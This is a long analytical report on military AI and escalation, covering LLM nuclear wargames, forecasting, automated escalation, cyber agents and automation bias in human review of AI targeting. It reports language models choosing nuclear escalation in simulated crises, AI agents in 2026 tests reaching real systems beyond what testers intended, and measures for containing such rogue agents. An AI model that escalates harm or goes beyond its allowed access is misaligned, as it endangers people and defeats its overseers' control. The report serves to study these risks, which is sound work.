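| Payne, 2026 | Led a state | Up to 40 turns | Yes, another model | Yes |
| Payne, 2025 | Chose for a state | One decision | No | No |
| Elbaum and Panter | Led a state | 14 days | Yes, copies of the same model | No |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advised a named state | One decision | No | No |
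| Chupilkin | Led a state | One decision | No | No |

The two studies count different things, which explains part of the contrast, though a large gap remains. The benchmark reports the share of answers that recommended nuclear use, while Payne's best-known figure, 95 percent, is the share of games in which anyone used nuclear weapons. An average game had about 16 turns, or about 31 moves by the two sides together. If each move independently had a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 percent of games would include at least one.

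The rewards for escalation also differed. In Payne's 2025 study, escalating had the same expected value as negotiating and a 75 percent chance of gaining nothing. In the tournament, escalating usually gained territory. A model that escalated only when doing so was advantageous would look peaceful in the 2025 study and dangerous in the tournament.

Deadlines also seem to affect a model more when it has to play through them. A closing window of opportunity made little difference in most of Chupilkin's scenarios, where it was one line in a list. In the benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear threats and use by at most 8 percentage points. In the tournament, GPT-5.2 had information that it was behind and would have no later turn to recover.

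A model's behavior can also drift over a long simulation. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three models and scored how much civilian harm they would cause. The average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, an increase that researchers would miss if they asked each question only once.

A low rate of escalation on single questions is therefore weak evidence that a model would still advise restraint ten hours into a crisis. Payne's tournament also doesn't show that a model would recommend nuclear strikes to a commander who stood to gain by stopping. Payne says 21 games are too few for robust statistics on every finding.

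### Forecasts of real events

None of these simulations involved a real adversary. When Claude forecast GPT-5.2's next move, it was predicting another language model that had probably been trained on much of the same writing about the Cold War. A real cabinet has rivalries, secrets and tired ministers, and its decisions may not follow the logic of books on strategy.

Forecasts of real conflicts provide a better test. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes several models' forecasts of how the war between the United States and Iran would end, made as the war unfolded. The models first predicted a diplomatic settlement, then moved away from this once the strikes started. Their later forecasts largely converged on a "hurting stalemate", with economic losses wearing down both sides. Changing a forecast in response to events is sensible, but a general who must decide before the first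 strike has only the early forecast.

Public forecasting tournaments offer more encouraging evidence, and AI forecasters reportedly did well in them in 2026. In these contests, people and AI systems estimate the probability of future events, such as two countries signing a ceasefire by a certain date. The organisers score the estimates once the outcomes are known. Because the events haven't happened yet, a model can't have memorised the answers.

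A good tournament score could still hide the errors that matter to the general. A common method is to take the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the true chance of wide escalation is 2 percent and a model says 11 percent. Over many such questions, its average penalty would exceed that of a perfect forecaster by:

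(0.11 − 0.02)² = 0.0081

Someone who answered 50 percent to every question would have an average penalty of 0.25, so the model's error would barely affect its ranking. But the same error would lead the general to wait when a full launch had the highest expected value.

The commander also needs a forecast for each of his three options, but he will see the result of only the one he chooses. If he orders the limited launch and the enemy quietly repairs its radars, he won't learn whether a full launch would have started a wider war. Tournament organisers can't score forecasts about actions nobody took, so a forecaster's strong tournament record gives the commander little assurance about the options he rejects.

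Most tournament forecasters also don't face an opponent who is trying to fool them. The enemy's leaders might guess that the general uses AI to read their military messages, and plant calm ones before an attack or alarming ones to deter him.

The general might learn more from a model's reasoning than from its final number. In one of Payne's games, Gemini wrote that an opponent who kept "crying wolf" might be hiding preparations for a strategic strike, but it forecast only a nuclear threat. The opponent, GPT-5.2, then made a move that ended in full strategic nuclear war. An officer who read the whole assessment would have seen the warning, though perhaps among many others that proved false.

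## Whether speed and autonomy make escalation more likely

An officer who finds a warning like Gemini's in a model's assessment needs time to decide whether to believe it. AI might give her more time by sorting the evidence faster, or leave her less because the enemy's software is fast too. People who worry that she will have less time describe several ways speed and autonomy could widen a war that neither side wanted to widen.

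### Less time to read signals

Governments in a crisis often communicate by moving their forces. Suppose one government pulls its bombers back from the border at noon to show that it wants to stop fighting. The enemy's analysts need about an hour to notice, decide that it isn't a trick and tell their ministers. If the enemy's automated systems launch three more strikes in that hour, the ministers will hear of the offer after their own side appears to have rejected it.

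Watson imagines a similar problem in the western Pacific. Software detects unusual fleet movements near a contested strait and classifies them as preparations to deploy missiles. It repositions missile defences and draws up options for striking the fleet first. Within minutes, political leaders receive a brief with confidence scores and recommended responses, although nobody is yet sure what the ships are doing. Repositioning the defences also sends the other side a signal that no leader chose to send.

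RAND's 2020 study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* predicts that machines will be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that there is less reason to worry, because software learns from past patterns and most past surveillance flights and troop movements have not led to war. Software trained on that record should therefore tend to treat a new deployment as routine.

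Such software would also be more likely to miss a real attack. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) describes a warning system that can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. More money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but for a given system, a stricter rule against one error generally allows more of the other.

### Pressure to strike first

Fear of a surprise attack can grow without new evidence. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined how a modest initial chance of attack might increase through a "multiplier" effect, as each side considers what the other fears.

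In an example with invented numbers, a general loses 20 if he strikes first, 100 if the enemy strikes first, and nothing if neither does. He should therefore strike if he thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 20 percent. He starts with 10 percent, his estimate of the chance that the enemy's leaders have already decided on war. But they may also attack because they fear him. He adds 8 percent for the chance that they don't want war but would attack if they saw a 10 percent risk of a strike from his side, which brings the total to 18 percent. He then adds 5 percent for the chance that they would hold out at a 10 percent risk but attack at 18. The total is now 23 percent, so he strikes. Enemy leaders who reason the same way may strike before he does.

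Speed can make going second worse. If the enemy's AI could find and destroy most of the general's missiles within an hour, he might lose 250 instead of 100 if he were struck first. He should then strike at any risk above 8 percent, so his first estimate of 10 percent would be enough. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 behaved somewhat like this when a deadline meant it could not recover later.

Forces that can survive a first strike weaken this pressure. Cold War governments put missiles in underground silos and submarines partly so that they could safely wait. Land forces often rely on mobile launchers for the same purpose, and software like the colonel's is good at finding them. An army could therefore make a crisis more dangerous by improving its surveillance, even if every strike still needed a person's approval.

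### Automated systems that react to each other

When both sides automate their responses, small risks can add up before anyone steps in. A simple model illustrates this, again with invented numbers. Each time the two sides' systems act and respond, there is a 1 percent chance of a serious misreading, such as taking a retreat for an attack. People need 30 minutes to understand what is happening and stop it. If p is the chance of a misreading in each exchange and n is the number of exchanges, then:

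P(at least one misreading) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Time per exchange | Chance of misreading in each | When the exchanges stop | Number of exchanges | Chance of at least one misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1% | People step in after 30 minutes | 3 | 3% |
| 10 seconds | 1% | People step in after 30 minutes | 180 | 84% |
| 10 seconds | 0.1% | People step in after 30 minutes | 180 | 16% |
| 10 seconds | 1% | Automatic pause after 2 minutes | 12 | 11% |

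Better software reduces the risk, but the improvement would have to be large. Engineers would have to cut misreadings to about one in 6,000 exchanges to bring the risk at ten-second intervals back down to 3 percent.

An automatic pause helps even if the software doesn't improve, provided that it stops both sides and people use it to look for mistakes. If officers simply restart the systems every two minutes, the systems will still complete 180 exchanges by the end of the half hour, and the risk will again be 84 percent. The Belfer Center at Harvard describes automated warning systems that can pause an engagement when they detect risk factors. Such a system would have to detect dangers the first system missed, which is harder if both depend on the same sensors.

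The formula assumes that misreadings are independent, meaning that one misreading doesn't change the chance of another. Software errors often aren't independent, because a program that misreads a certain radar signal once will probably misread it every time. As an extreme case, suppose that 1 percent of crises contain a signal that fools the software and the rest contain none. The chance of at least one misreading in a crisis is then 1 percent at any speed. But in a crisis that contains the signal, fast systems would make the same mistake 180 times in half an hour, while slow ones would make it three times.

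In the model, a ten-second exchange also carries the same risk as a ten-minute one. Less happens in ten seconds, so there may be less to misread. If the risk were 1 percent for every ten minutes of fighting, the total over half an hour would be about 3 percent however fast the systems ran. Nobody seems to know whether risk grows mainly with the number of exchanges or with elapsed time, and the case against speed depends heavily on the answer.

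Not every misreading leads to a wider war. If only one in ten did, the risk of a wider war in the fast case would be about 16 percent.

Few weapons could complete an exchange in ten seconds. Junichi Fukuda, in an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, lists those that work at machine speed, including cyber and electronic defences, missile defences and the systems that protect vehicles from rockets. He thinks loitering drones are usually slow enough for people to take part in the decision, and he expects such slower systems to be the most common. The 84 percent figure is therefore more relevant to a fight between cyber agents than to one between drones and missile launchers.

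### The flash crash of 2010

The usual real-world example of machines reacting to each other is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, on which Brown, Gould and Hamilton modeled their military circuit breakers. Investors were already worried about European debt that day. At 2:32 p.m., according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*, a mutual fund company started a program to sell $4.1 billion of E-Mini futures contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index.

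According to the timeline in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Investors trying to reduce their holdings had sold about 80,000 in all, while those trying to increase theirs had bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the CME, the exchange where the contracts trade, stopped trading in them for five seconds. Selling then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover, though the fund's program kept selling until 2:51. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index had fallen by nearly 1,000 points but ended the day down 348.

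CME Group (2010) said the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. It had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports the claim.

Brown, Gould and Hamilton say in an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that investigators found that high-speed trading programs were the main cause of the crash. MarketWatch's summary of the investigators' report, the CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, puts more weight on the large seller's algorithm. If that algorithm was mainly to blame, then in war one army could start an escalation spiral with a single badly designed system, even if the enemy's systems were working normally. Drum (2010), writing in Mother Jones, took little comfort from the finding that nobody had manipulated the market. Regulators can watch for manipulation, but here a large, legitimate order was enough to set off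 the crash.

The comparison holds in some respects. Nobody wanted the crash, each program followed its instructions, and the worst of it happened faster than people could respond.

But markets have checks that wars lack. Low prices attract buyers, so a crash tends to create the conditions for recovery. Fear of a wider war can give armies a reason to stop, but it can also lead them to strike first. Exchanges can also cancel trades made at absurd prices, and CME Group called for uniform rules on doing so, but an army cannot undo a missile strike.

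### Wargames with human players

RAND's 2020 study included a wargame set in a future East Asia. Human players played out a conflict in which China, the United States and American allies had large numbers of AI and autonomous systems. Fukuda's article describes the players' moves.

China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system, but this had little effect because the carrier was so old-fashioned. The United States and Japan then held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

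Next, on its AI's instructions, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine operations, which sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The two countries judged this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, which withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

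RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In Fukuda's account, other causes seem at least as important. The Americans didn't understand the AI-directed blockade, and the Chinese side may have thought that attacking unmanned ships and aircraft carried little risk. He says Japan and the United States sank the submarine after judging China's behaviour, which sounds more like a considered decision than an automatic response.

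RAND also thought escalation was less likely when people make the decisions and mostly machines are exposed to attack, because a government has less reason to avenge a drone than a crew. It thought escalation was very likely when machines decide and people are exposed. In the game, Japan and the United States were closer to the first case and China to the second. The allies' more cautious arrangement also left them reacting to China's moves.

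This was one game, and different players might have behaved differently. RAND's players also didn't repeat the crisis with slower systems, so there is no way to tell how much speed contributed to the escalation. In September 2026, War on the Rocks published an argument for designing games as experiments that researchers would run many times with controlled variables.

CSIS had run a similar experiment in 2023. It recruited 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security to lead an invented nuclear power, Green, in a crisis with another, Purple, over Green's small ally. It randomly assigned them to two groups and gave both the same scenario, except that only one group knew how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and intelligence services. Purple followed a script that escalated from a crisis to limited strikes on the ally, then to conventional attacks on targets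 that included Green's early-warning radars and bomber bases.

On most measures, CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Both combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure and saw similar risks of nuclear escalation. But in the last round, players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, while those who didn't chose a heavier conventional attack. The second group argued that Green had to "escalate to de-escalate".

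CSIS varied what players knew about the enemy's AI but not the speed of events, so we can learn little about speed from the result. It suggests that secrecy about military AI could make an enemy hit harder. If the general's side hides what its software can do, the enemy may assume the worst once serious fighting begins. But with 29 players and many comparisons, one significant result could be due to chance.

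In another game, an AI's caution may have encouraged escalation. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a simulated crisis over Taiwan in which a human team playing China faced two versions of the US National Security Council, one made up of people and the other run by AI. The team backed down against the human council, but against the AI council it attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu in preparation for an invasion of Taiwan. The institute thinks this was partly because the AI council had signalled that it wanted to minimise confrontation, while the human council had seemed readier to fight. It accepts that other factors may have contributed. One may be that the AI council ignored some of the questions it received.

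### Evidence that the use of AI matters less

The Atlantic Council's 2026 study *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* concludes that escalation depends on the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties, and that using AI doesn't in itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold. The study was part of a project with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist and drew on expert interviews, scenario modelling and a closed workshop in Washington. Workshop participants considered an imaginary attack in the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones, and ranked possible responses by how escalatory they seemed. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They regarded a nuclear explosion intended to disable electronics as politically unacceptable.

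The participants were discussing what NATO should do in a crisis, and they had time to talk it through. They may not have been good judges of what Moscow would do, or of what they would do themselves with ten minutes to decide. According to the study, the speed and opacity of AI do leave more room for error and miscalculation. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that AI is provocative in itself, but not against the idea that AI can lead to escalation through haste and confusion.

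Tempo could also affect the factors that the Atlantic Council thinks matter. If software lets an army strike 200 targets in a day instead of 20, there will usually be more damage and more deaths. The enemy may then retaliate harder, even if it doesn't care that AI was involved.

An earlier RAND study for the US Air Force found that single technologies usually enable failures of deterrence but are seldom the main cause. According to the study, the danger is greatest when several technologies together worsen older problems. In the general's war, better AI might matter little if both sides could hide their missiles and talk to each other, but it might matter a great deal if the missiles were accurate and the hotline was jammed.

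### How speed might help

Speed can also end a fight before much has gone wrong. In the exchange model, if one side wins after five exchanges, the chance of a misreading is about 5 percent, even if each exchange takes only ten seconds. But it is hard to know in advance that the enemy will stop after five, because leaders who have lost their radars may fight on with whatever they have left.

Fast analysis could give leaders more time to think. Suppose a missile will land in 30 minutes, and analysts need 20 of them to work out what it is and where it is going. If software reduces that to two minutes, the leaders have 28 minutes to decide instead of ten. They lose that extra time if they use the software to fire back after three minutes. Watson argues that forces must govern their own speed, and that those able to do so under pressure will have the advantage.

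Some of CSIS's players wanted to attack the enemy's decision software for a similar reason. They hoped to slow the crisis and give people on both sides time to respond. Others worried that cutting an enemy's communications would leave its algorithms producing advice from old information. The general should worry about this too, because when his agent blinds the border radars, any software that advises the enemy's leaders has to work without radar data.

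The danger of escalation may discourage governments from starting a fight. Schelling argued that a limited war can deter because neither side can be sure of keeping it limited. He imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that might set off total war on any given day, and would keep spinning until the Russians met his demands. The daily odds had to be low so that the Russians would probably have time to comply. Automated forces could act too fast to allow that time. If each exchange carries a 1 percent risk of a serious misreading, the first one comes after 100 exchanges on average. That takes nearly 17 hours if each exchange lasts ten minutes, but only about 17 minutes if each lasts ten seconds, so a cabinet that needed an hour to meet would usually be too late.

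Schelling also warned against taking comfort from a crisis that ends well. Surviving a round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. If two armies connect their automated systems to live weapons and get through their first crisis without an accident, they will still know very little about the risk.

### Cyber operations

Machine speed is most plausible in cyber attacks, but speed has not been the main limit on them so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that cyber weapons have almost always served tactical purposes, despite decades of predictions that they would have broad and lasting strategic effects. He says this is because attackers struggle to predict what their operations will do, have to work within complicated rules on secrecy, and can't assemble enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks at scale.

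Sulmeyer expects AI, especially agents, to help most with the shortage of experts. That shortage has acted as an unintended restraint. A general with enough specialists for three operations has to pick the three he most wants, and his staff can think hard about each. With agents, he might run a hundred. If each operation had an independent 2 percent chance of spreading to a system he didn't mean to attack, the chance of at least one such accident would rise from about 6 percent to about 87 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the danger of relieving the shortage before solving the problem of predicting an operation's effects.

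More people will be able to attack as well. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that by April 2026, AI had made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise, than the language models of 2025 had. In an earlier RAND study, people who used AI for such tasks gained no statistically significant advantage. If a power station fails during the general's war, the culprit might now be the enemy, an ally acting alone or an angry student, and his government would have to work out which before retaliating.

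Armed forces are likely to use such agents over the next few years for work ranging from logistics to offensive cyber operations, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026).

### Agents that act outside their orders

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had breaches in 2026 in which AI agents being tested reached real systems that the testers had not intended them to reach. Baldoni calls these breaches an early warning. The tests used commercial models, so they don't show how often a military agent would stray, but they do give the general reason not to treat the risk as zero.

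Suppose he again puts the chance of wide escalation after a limited launch at 2 percent, which gives the launch an expected value of 3.75, compared with −5 for waiting. Now add a chance r that the agent spreads from the border radars into the enemy's nuclear warning system, and that the enemy then escalates widely, for a score of −300:

EV(limited launch) = 3.75(1 − r) − 300r

Launching is better than waiting only if r is below about 2.9 percent. Even if a general has told his agent to stay in the border network and has tested it 50 times without an accident, he can't be confident that the risk is that low, because an agent with a 5 percent chance of straying each time would pass 50 tests in a row about one time in 13.

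He therefore needs limits that work even if the agent ignores its instructions. He could give it passwords that open only the border radars and expire at dawn. He could also have it access the enemy's network from his own servers, so that his staff could stop it by cutting the connection. Baldoni's measures for containing a rogue agent, such as revoking its access or suspending it, apply to systems that the company controls. If the general's agent copies itself onto the enemy's computers, he can no longer rely on these measures. But an agent that depends on a connection will also stop if the enemy cuts that connection, and the attack may fail halfway.

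People may also have too little time to intervene. Harvard's Davis Center describes a simulation called Red Horizon in which participants had to stop an AI-run missile launch. With 40 seconds left and no way to recall missiles after launch, one person had to cancel every system around the world by hand. He was on the loop, in the terms used here, because he had the formal power to stop the operation, but he had almost no time to use it.

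If an agent strays, the enemy won't know it was an accident. Baldoni writes that investigators would have to establish whether someone ordered the harmful behaviour, the agent acted unexpectedly by itself, it malfunctioned, or someone else had taken control of it. The Atlantic Council adds that complex military AI can fail on its own in ways that are hard to tell apart from foreign interference. The enemy's leaders might therefore blame the general for a fault in their own warning system, especially if they had just found his agent in their radars.

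## Whether human review stops operations that should not go ahead

In Red Horizon, one man had 40 seconds to cancel every launch. Officers who review targets selected by a machine may face a milder version of this problem. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that decision support software has escaped close policy scrutiny because of a flawed assumption that it leaves people in control.

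### What a veto needs

If the colonel has a doubt about the launcher, she needs time to look again and information from a source other than the software that proposed the strike, such as a second sensor or a patrol that can see the road. Her refusal has to stop the drone, even if a superior can overrule her later, and refusing must not damage her career.

A human reviewer needs time, clear information and the freedom to refuse, and having more of one doesn't make up for lacking another. An extra hour doesn't help her much if she can only spend it looking at the same blurred picture. Even with a clear picture, she may not be able to stop an operation if her general treats every refusal as cowardice.

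Refusing a strike can carry a penalty even if nobody threatens the reviewer. If she refuses to approve a strike on a suspected launcher and it fires on a city the next morning, everyone will know she let it go. If she approves the strike and the target was actually a lorry full of refugees, investigators may never reach the wreck. Hegseth's memo on counter-drone equipment creates a similar imbalance by requiring officials who reject a request to sign an explanation.

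### How much time a reviewer has

The average time available for each decision is easy to calculate:

time per decision = reviewers × hours worked ÷ proposals

If ten officers each work ten hours and divide 1,000 proposed targets among them, they have six minutes to review each one. If better software raises the number of proposed targets to 5,000 and nobody hires more officers, they have 72 seconds for each.

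Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 proposals are bad, meaning that a well-informed officer with plenty of time would refuse them. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of these lets 10 through, and one who catches 30 percent lets 35 through. The number of proposals matters as much as the catch rate:

| Proposals | Time for each | Bad proposals | Share caught | Bad strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 minutes | 50 | 80% | 10 |
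| 1,000 | 6 minutes | 50 | 30% | 35 |
| 5,000 | 72 seconds | 250 | 80% | 50 |
| 5,000 | 72 seconds | 250 | 30% | 175 |

If the extra haste lowered the catch rate from 80 to 30 percent, the number of bad strikes would rise from 10 to 175, even though the software was no less accurate. These catch rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure because an army doesn't learn about all its mistakes.

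In the American exercises, about 20 people matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000, which suggests that staff time per target could fall to roughly a hundredth if the number of targets stayed the same. Much of the lost time was probably clerical, such as copying coordinates from one system to another, so the time for judgement may have fallen much less. But clerical work can also catch errors, as when an analyst copying coordinates by hand notices that they point to a hospital.

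Reviewers also refuse some good proposals. If the careful reviewer refuses 5 percent of the 950 good ones, that makes about 48 mistaken refusals, compared with 40 correct ones. A commander who looked into the refusals would find that more than half were wrong, and might well tell the reviewer to be less strict.

Making the software more accurate may do little to reduce the number of bad strikes that get past human review. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Someone who has seen the machine be right 500 times in a row has little reason to check the next answer closely. Suppose a system proposes 50 bad strikes and reviewers catch 80 percent of them, so ten get through. If an improved system proposed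 only 10 bad strikes but its reviewers relaxed and caught 10 percent, nine would still get through.

### Errors that the machine and the reviewer share

The calculation so far assumes that a careful reviewer can see what is wrong. Suppose an old database lists a building as a barracks, although the army moved out years ago, and the software proposes the building because of that listing. When the reviewer checks the proposal, her screen shows the word "barracks" from the same database, so it does not reveal the error.

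Let B be the number of bad proposals, s the share of them whose error also appears in the reviewer's own information, and c the share of the rest that she catches. Then:

bad strikes = B × [s + (1 − s)(1 − c)]

Suppose an AI system proposes 50 bad strikes and a human reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors she does not share with it. If they share no errors, 10 bad strikes get through, but if they share half, 30 do. Giving the reviewer unlimited time can at best reduce the 30 to 25, and adding a second, equally careful reviewer at the same screen reduces it only to 26. A new source of information that exposes half of the shared errors reduces it to 20 without another reviewer, so an army with money for one improvement should probably buy the source.

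Machine learning makes shared errors harder to spot. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would not necessarily work well on images of Germany or Russia. People cannot always see that a system's performance has dropped. ARI warns that a targeting algorithm moved to a new theatre will give confident but wrong answers. A confidence score of 95 percent would then reassure the colonel about a wrong answer. ARI also notes that it is unclear whether analysts could really assess the AI's recommendations in the war with Iran, a question that became more pressing after the strike on a school in Minab.

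Kreps proposes that every AI-assisted recommendation carry a record of its time, the model version, the thresholds in use and the supporting evidence, mainly so that investigators can reconstruct decisions afterwards. The record might also help a reviewer notice that two apparently separate reports came from the same satellite image.

### What experiments have found

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether people defer to machines too much. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they completed ten real ones, in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

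In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, described in the instructions as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers about 23 percent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the chance of changing was 20 percent among those who knew least about the technology, peaked at 25 percent among those with a moderate background in AI, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge produces too much confidence. However, the differences are modest, and changing an answer isn't automation bias if the advice is good.

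Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group.

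Those percentages understate the danger because they include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. The public sample had also scored only 52 percent in practice, close to chance, compared with 77 percent for the cadets, so they had more reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, and they think it may come from the cadets' training.

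Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. The paper calls this algorithm aversion, an unjustified distrust of machines, but the figure probably includes many people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice. The paper counts 516, so it seems to have included nearly all of them, including those where the AI agreed with the cadet. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

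The experiment's design may also have protected participants from automation bias, because they gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. An officer using Maven sees the yellow box first and may never form an independent view of what is inside it. Armies could do the same as the experiment by hiding the label until the reviewer has said what she thinks the object is, though this would slow the review.

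*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, is the largest recent test with military participants. According to its abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

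In a Carnegie Endowment account (2026), apparently of the same research, participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias but urged caution about relying on a single study.

These results should make us less sure that officers will approve whatever a machine proposes, but they don't show how many bad proposals officers would catch. A reviewer could be slightly more skeptical of a machine's proposals than of a human analyst's and still approve nearly all of both. The finding about detailed information is reassuring only if the information is correct, because a convincing explanation of a mistaken proposal could remove a doubt that should have stopped the strike. In a real headquarters, a human analyst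 may also include the machine's finding in their own report, so the officer who approves the strike may not know that a machine was involved.

Experiments also leave out most of the pressures that wear reviewers down. A survey participant who refuses a strike doesn't have to justify the decision to a general or review hundreds more strikes within a few hours.

People can also cause a disaster by rejecting a correct machine output. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues go further than Kreps and say that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. If they are right, the crew would have prevented these deaths by trusting the system.

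### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, first a British Tornado, killing its two crew, and then a US Navy jet, killing its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made an error, and organisational practice favoured leaving the system on its automatic settings.

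The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew believed it was heading for them and had little time to question this. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked the wider view of the airspace that other units had. They had the authority to hold fire but lacked the time and the second source of information that might have given them a reason to do so.

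The Patriot system followed fixed rules, so engineers could trace what had gone wrong. ARI points out that this may not be possible with machine-learning systems. If an army can't explain an error, it will struggle to teach the next crew what to look for.

### Review times in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told them that reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers said the military knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

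If those figures are right, reviewing all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, or a working week for five people. Checking that a target is male would catch very few of the errors, since a civilian man with a militant's old phone would pass.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to independently verify that each target was lawful. Kahn and colleagues also think early reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably incorrect. Drawing on a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike.

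Outsiders can't settle the dispute without records of individual reviews. Even on the military's account, how many errors a review could catch depends on what "independently" meant. An analyst could catch a mistake in how the database had combined the original intercepts by opening them, but not by rereading the database entry. And if commanders had decided to accept a lower level of confidence, a reviewer could follow the rules and still approve many strikes on the wrong people.

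### Early AI-assisted strikes in Somalia

The United States introduced Maven's computer vision to Somalia in December 2017, according to Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in the country since 2007. It compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures:

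| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If civilian deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. Deadlier strikes account for the other 19 of the 54 additional deaths. Maven's goals included finding more targets and speeding up strikes, so it might have contributed to the larger number of strikes even if it never misidentified anyone.

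But other changes could explain much of the rise. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Maven may have had no effect on civilian deaths. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), the version of the analysis that Airwars published with a partner, accepts that it is nearly impossible to draw significant conclusions about AI's role.

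The administration's policy changes made it harder for officers to refuse a strike, whatever the software did. An officer who must be nearly certain before approving a strike has a clear reason to refuse a doubtful one. Without that standard, the same officer may have to approve the strike after watching the same video. The changes came just as the software began to propose targets.

The early software also made many errors for reviewers to catch. Katrina Manson writes in *Project Maven* that the first models correctly detected less than 30 percent of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

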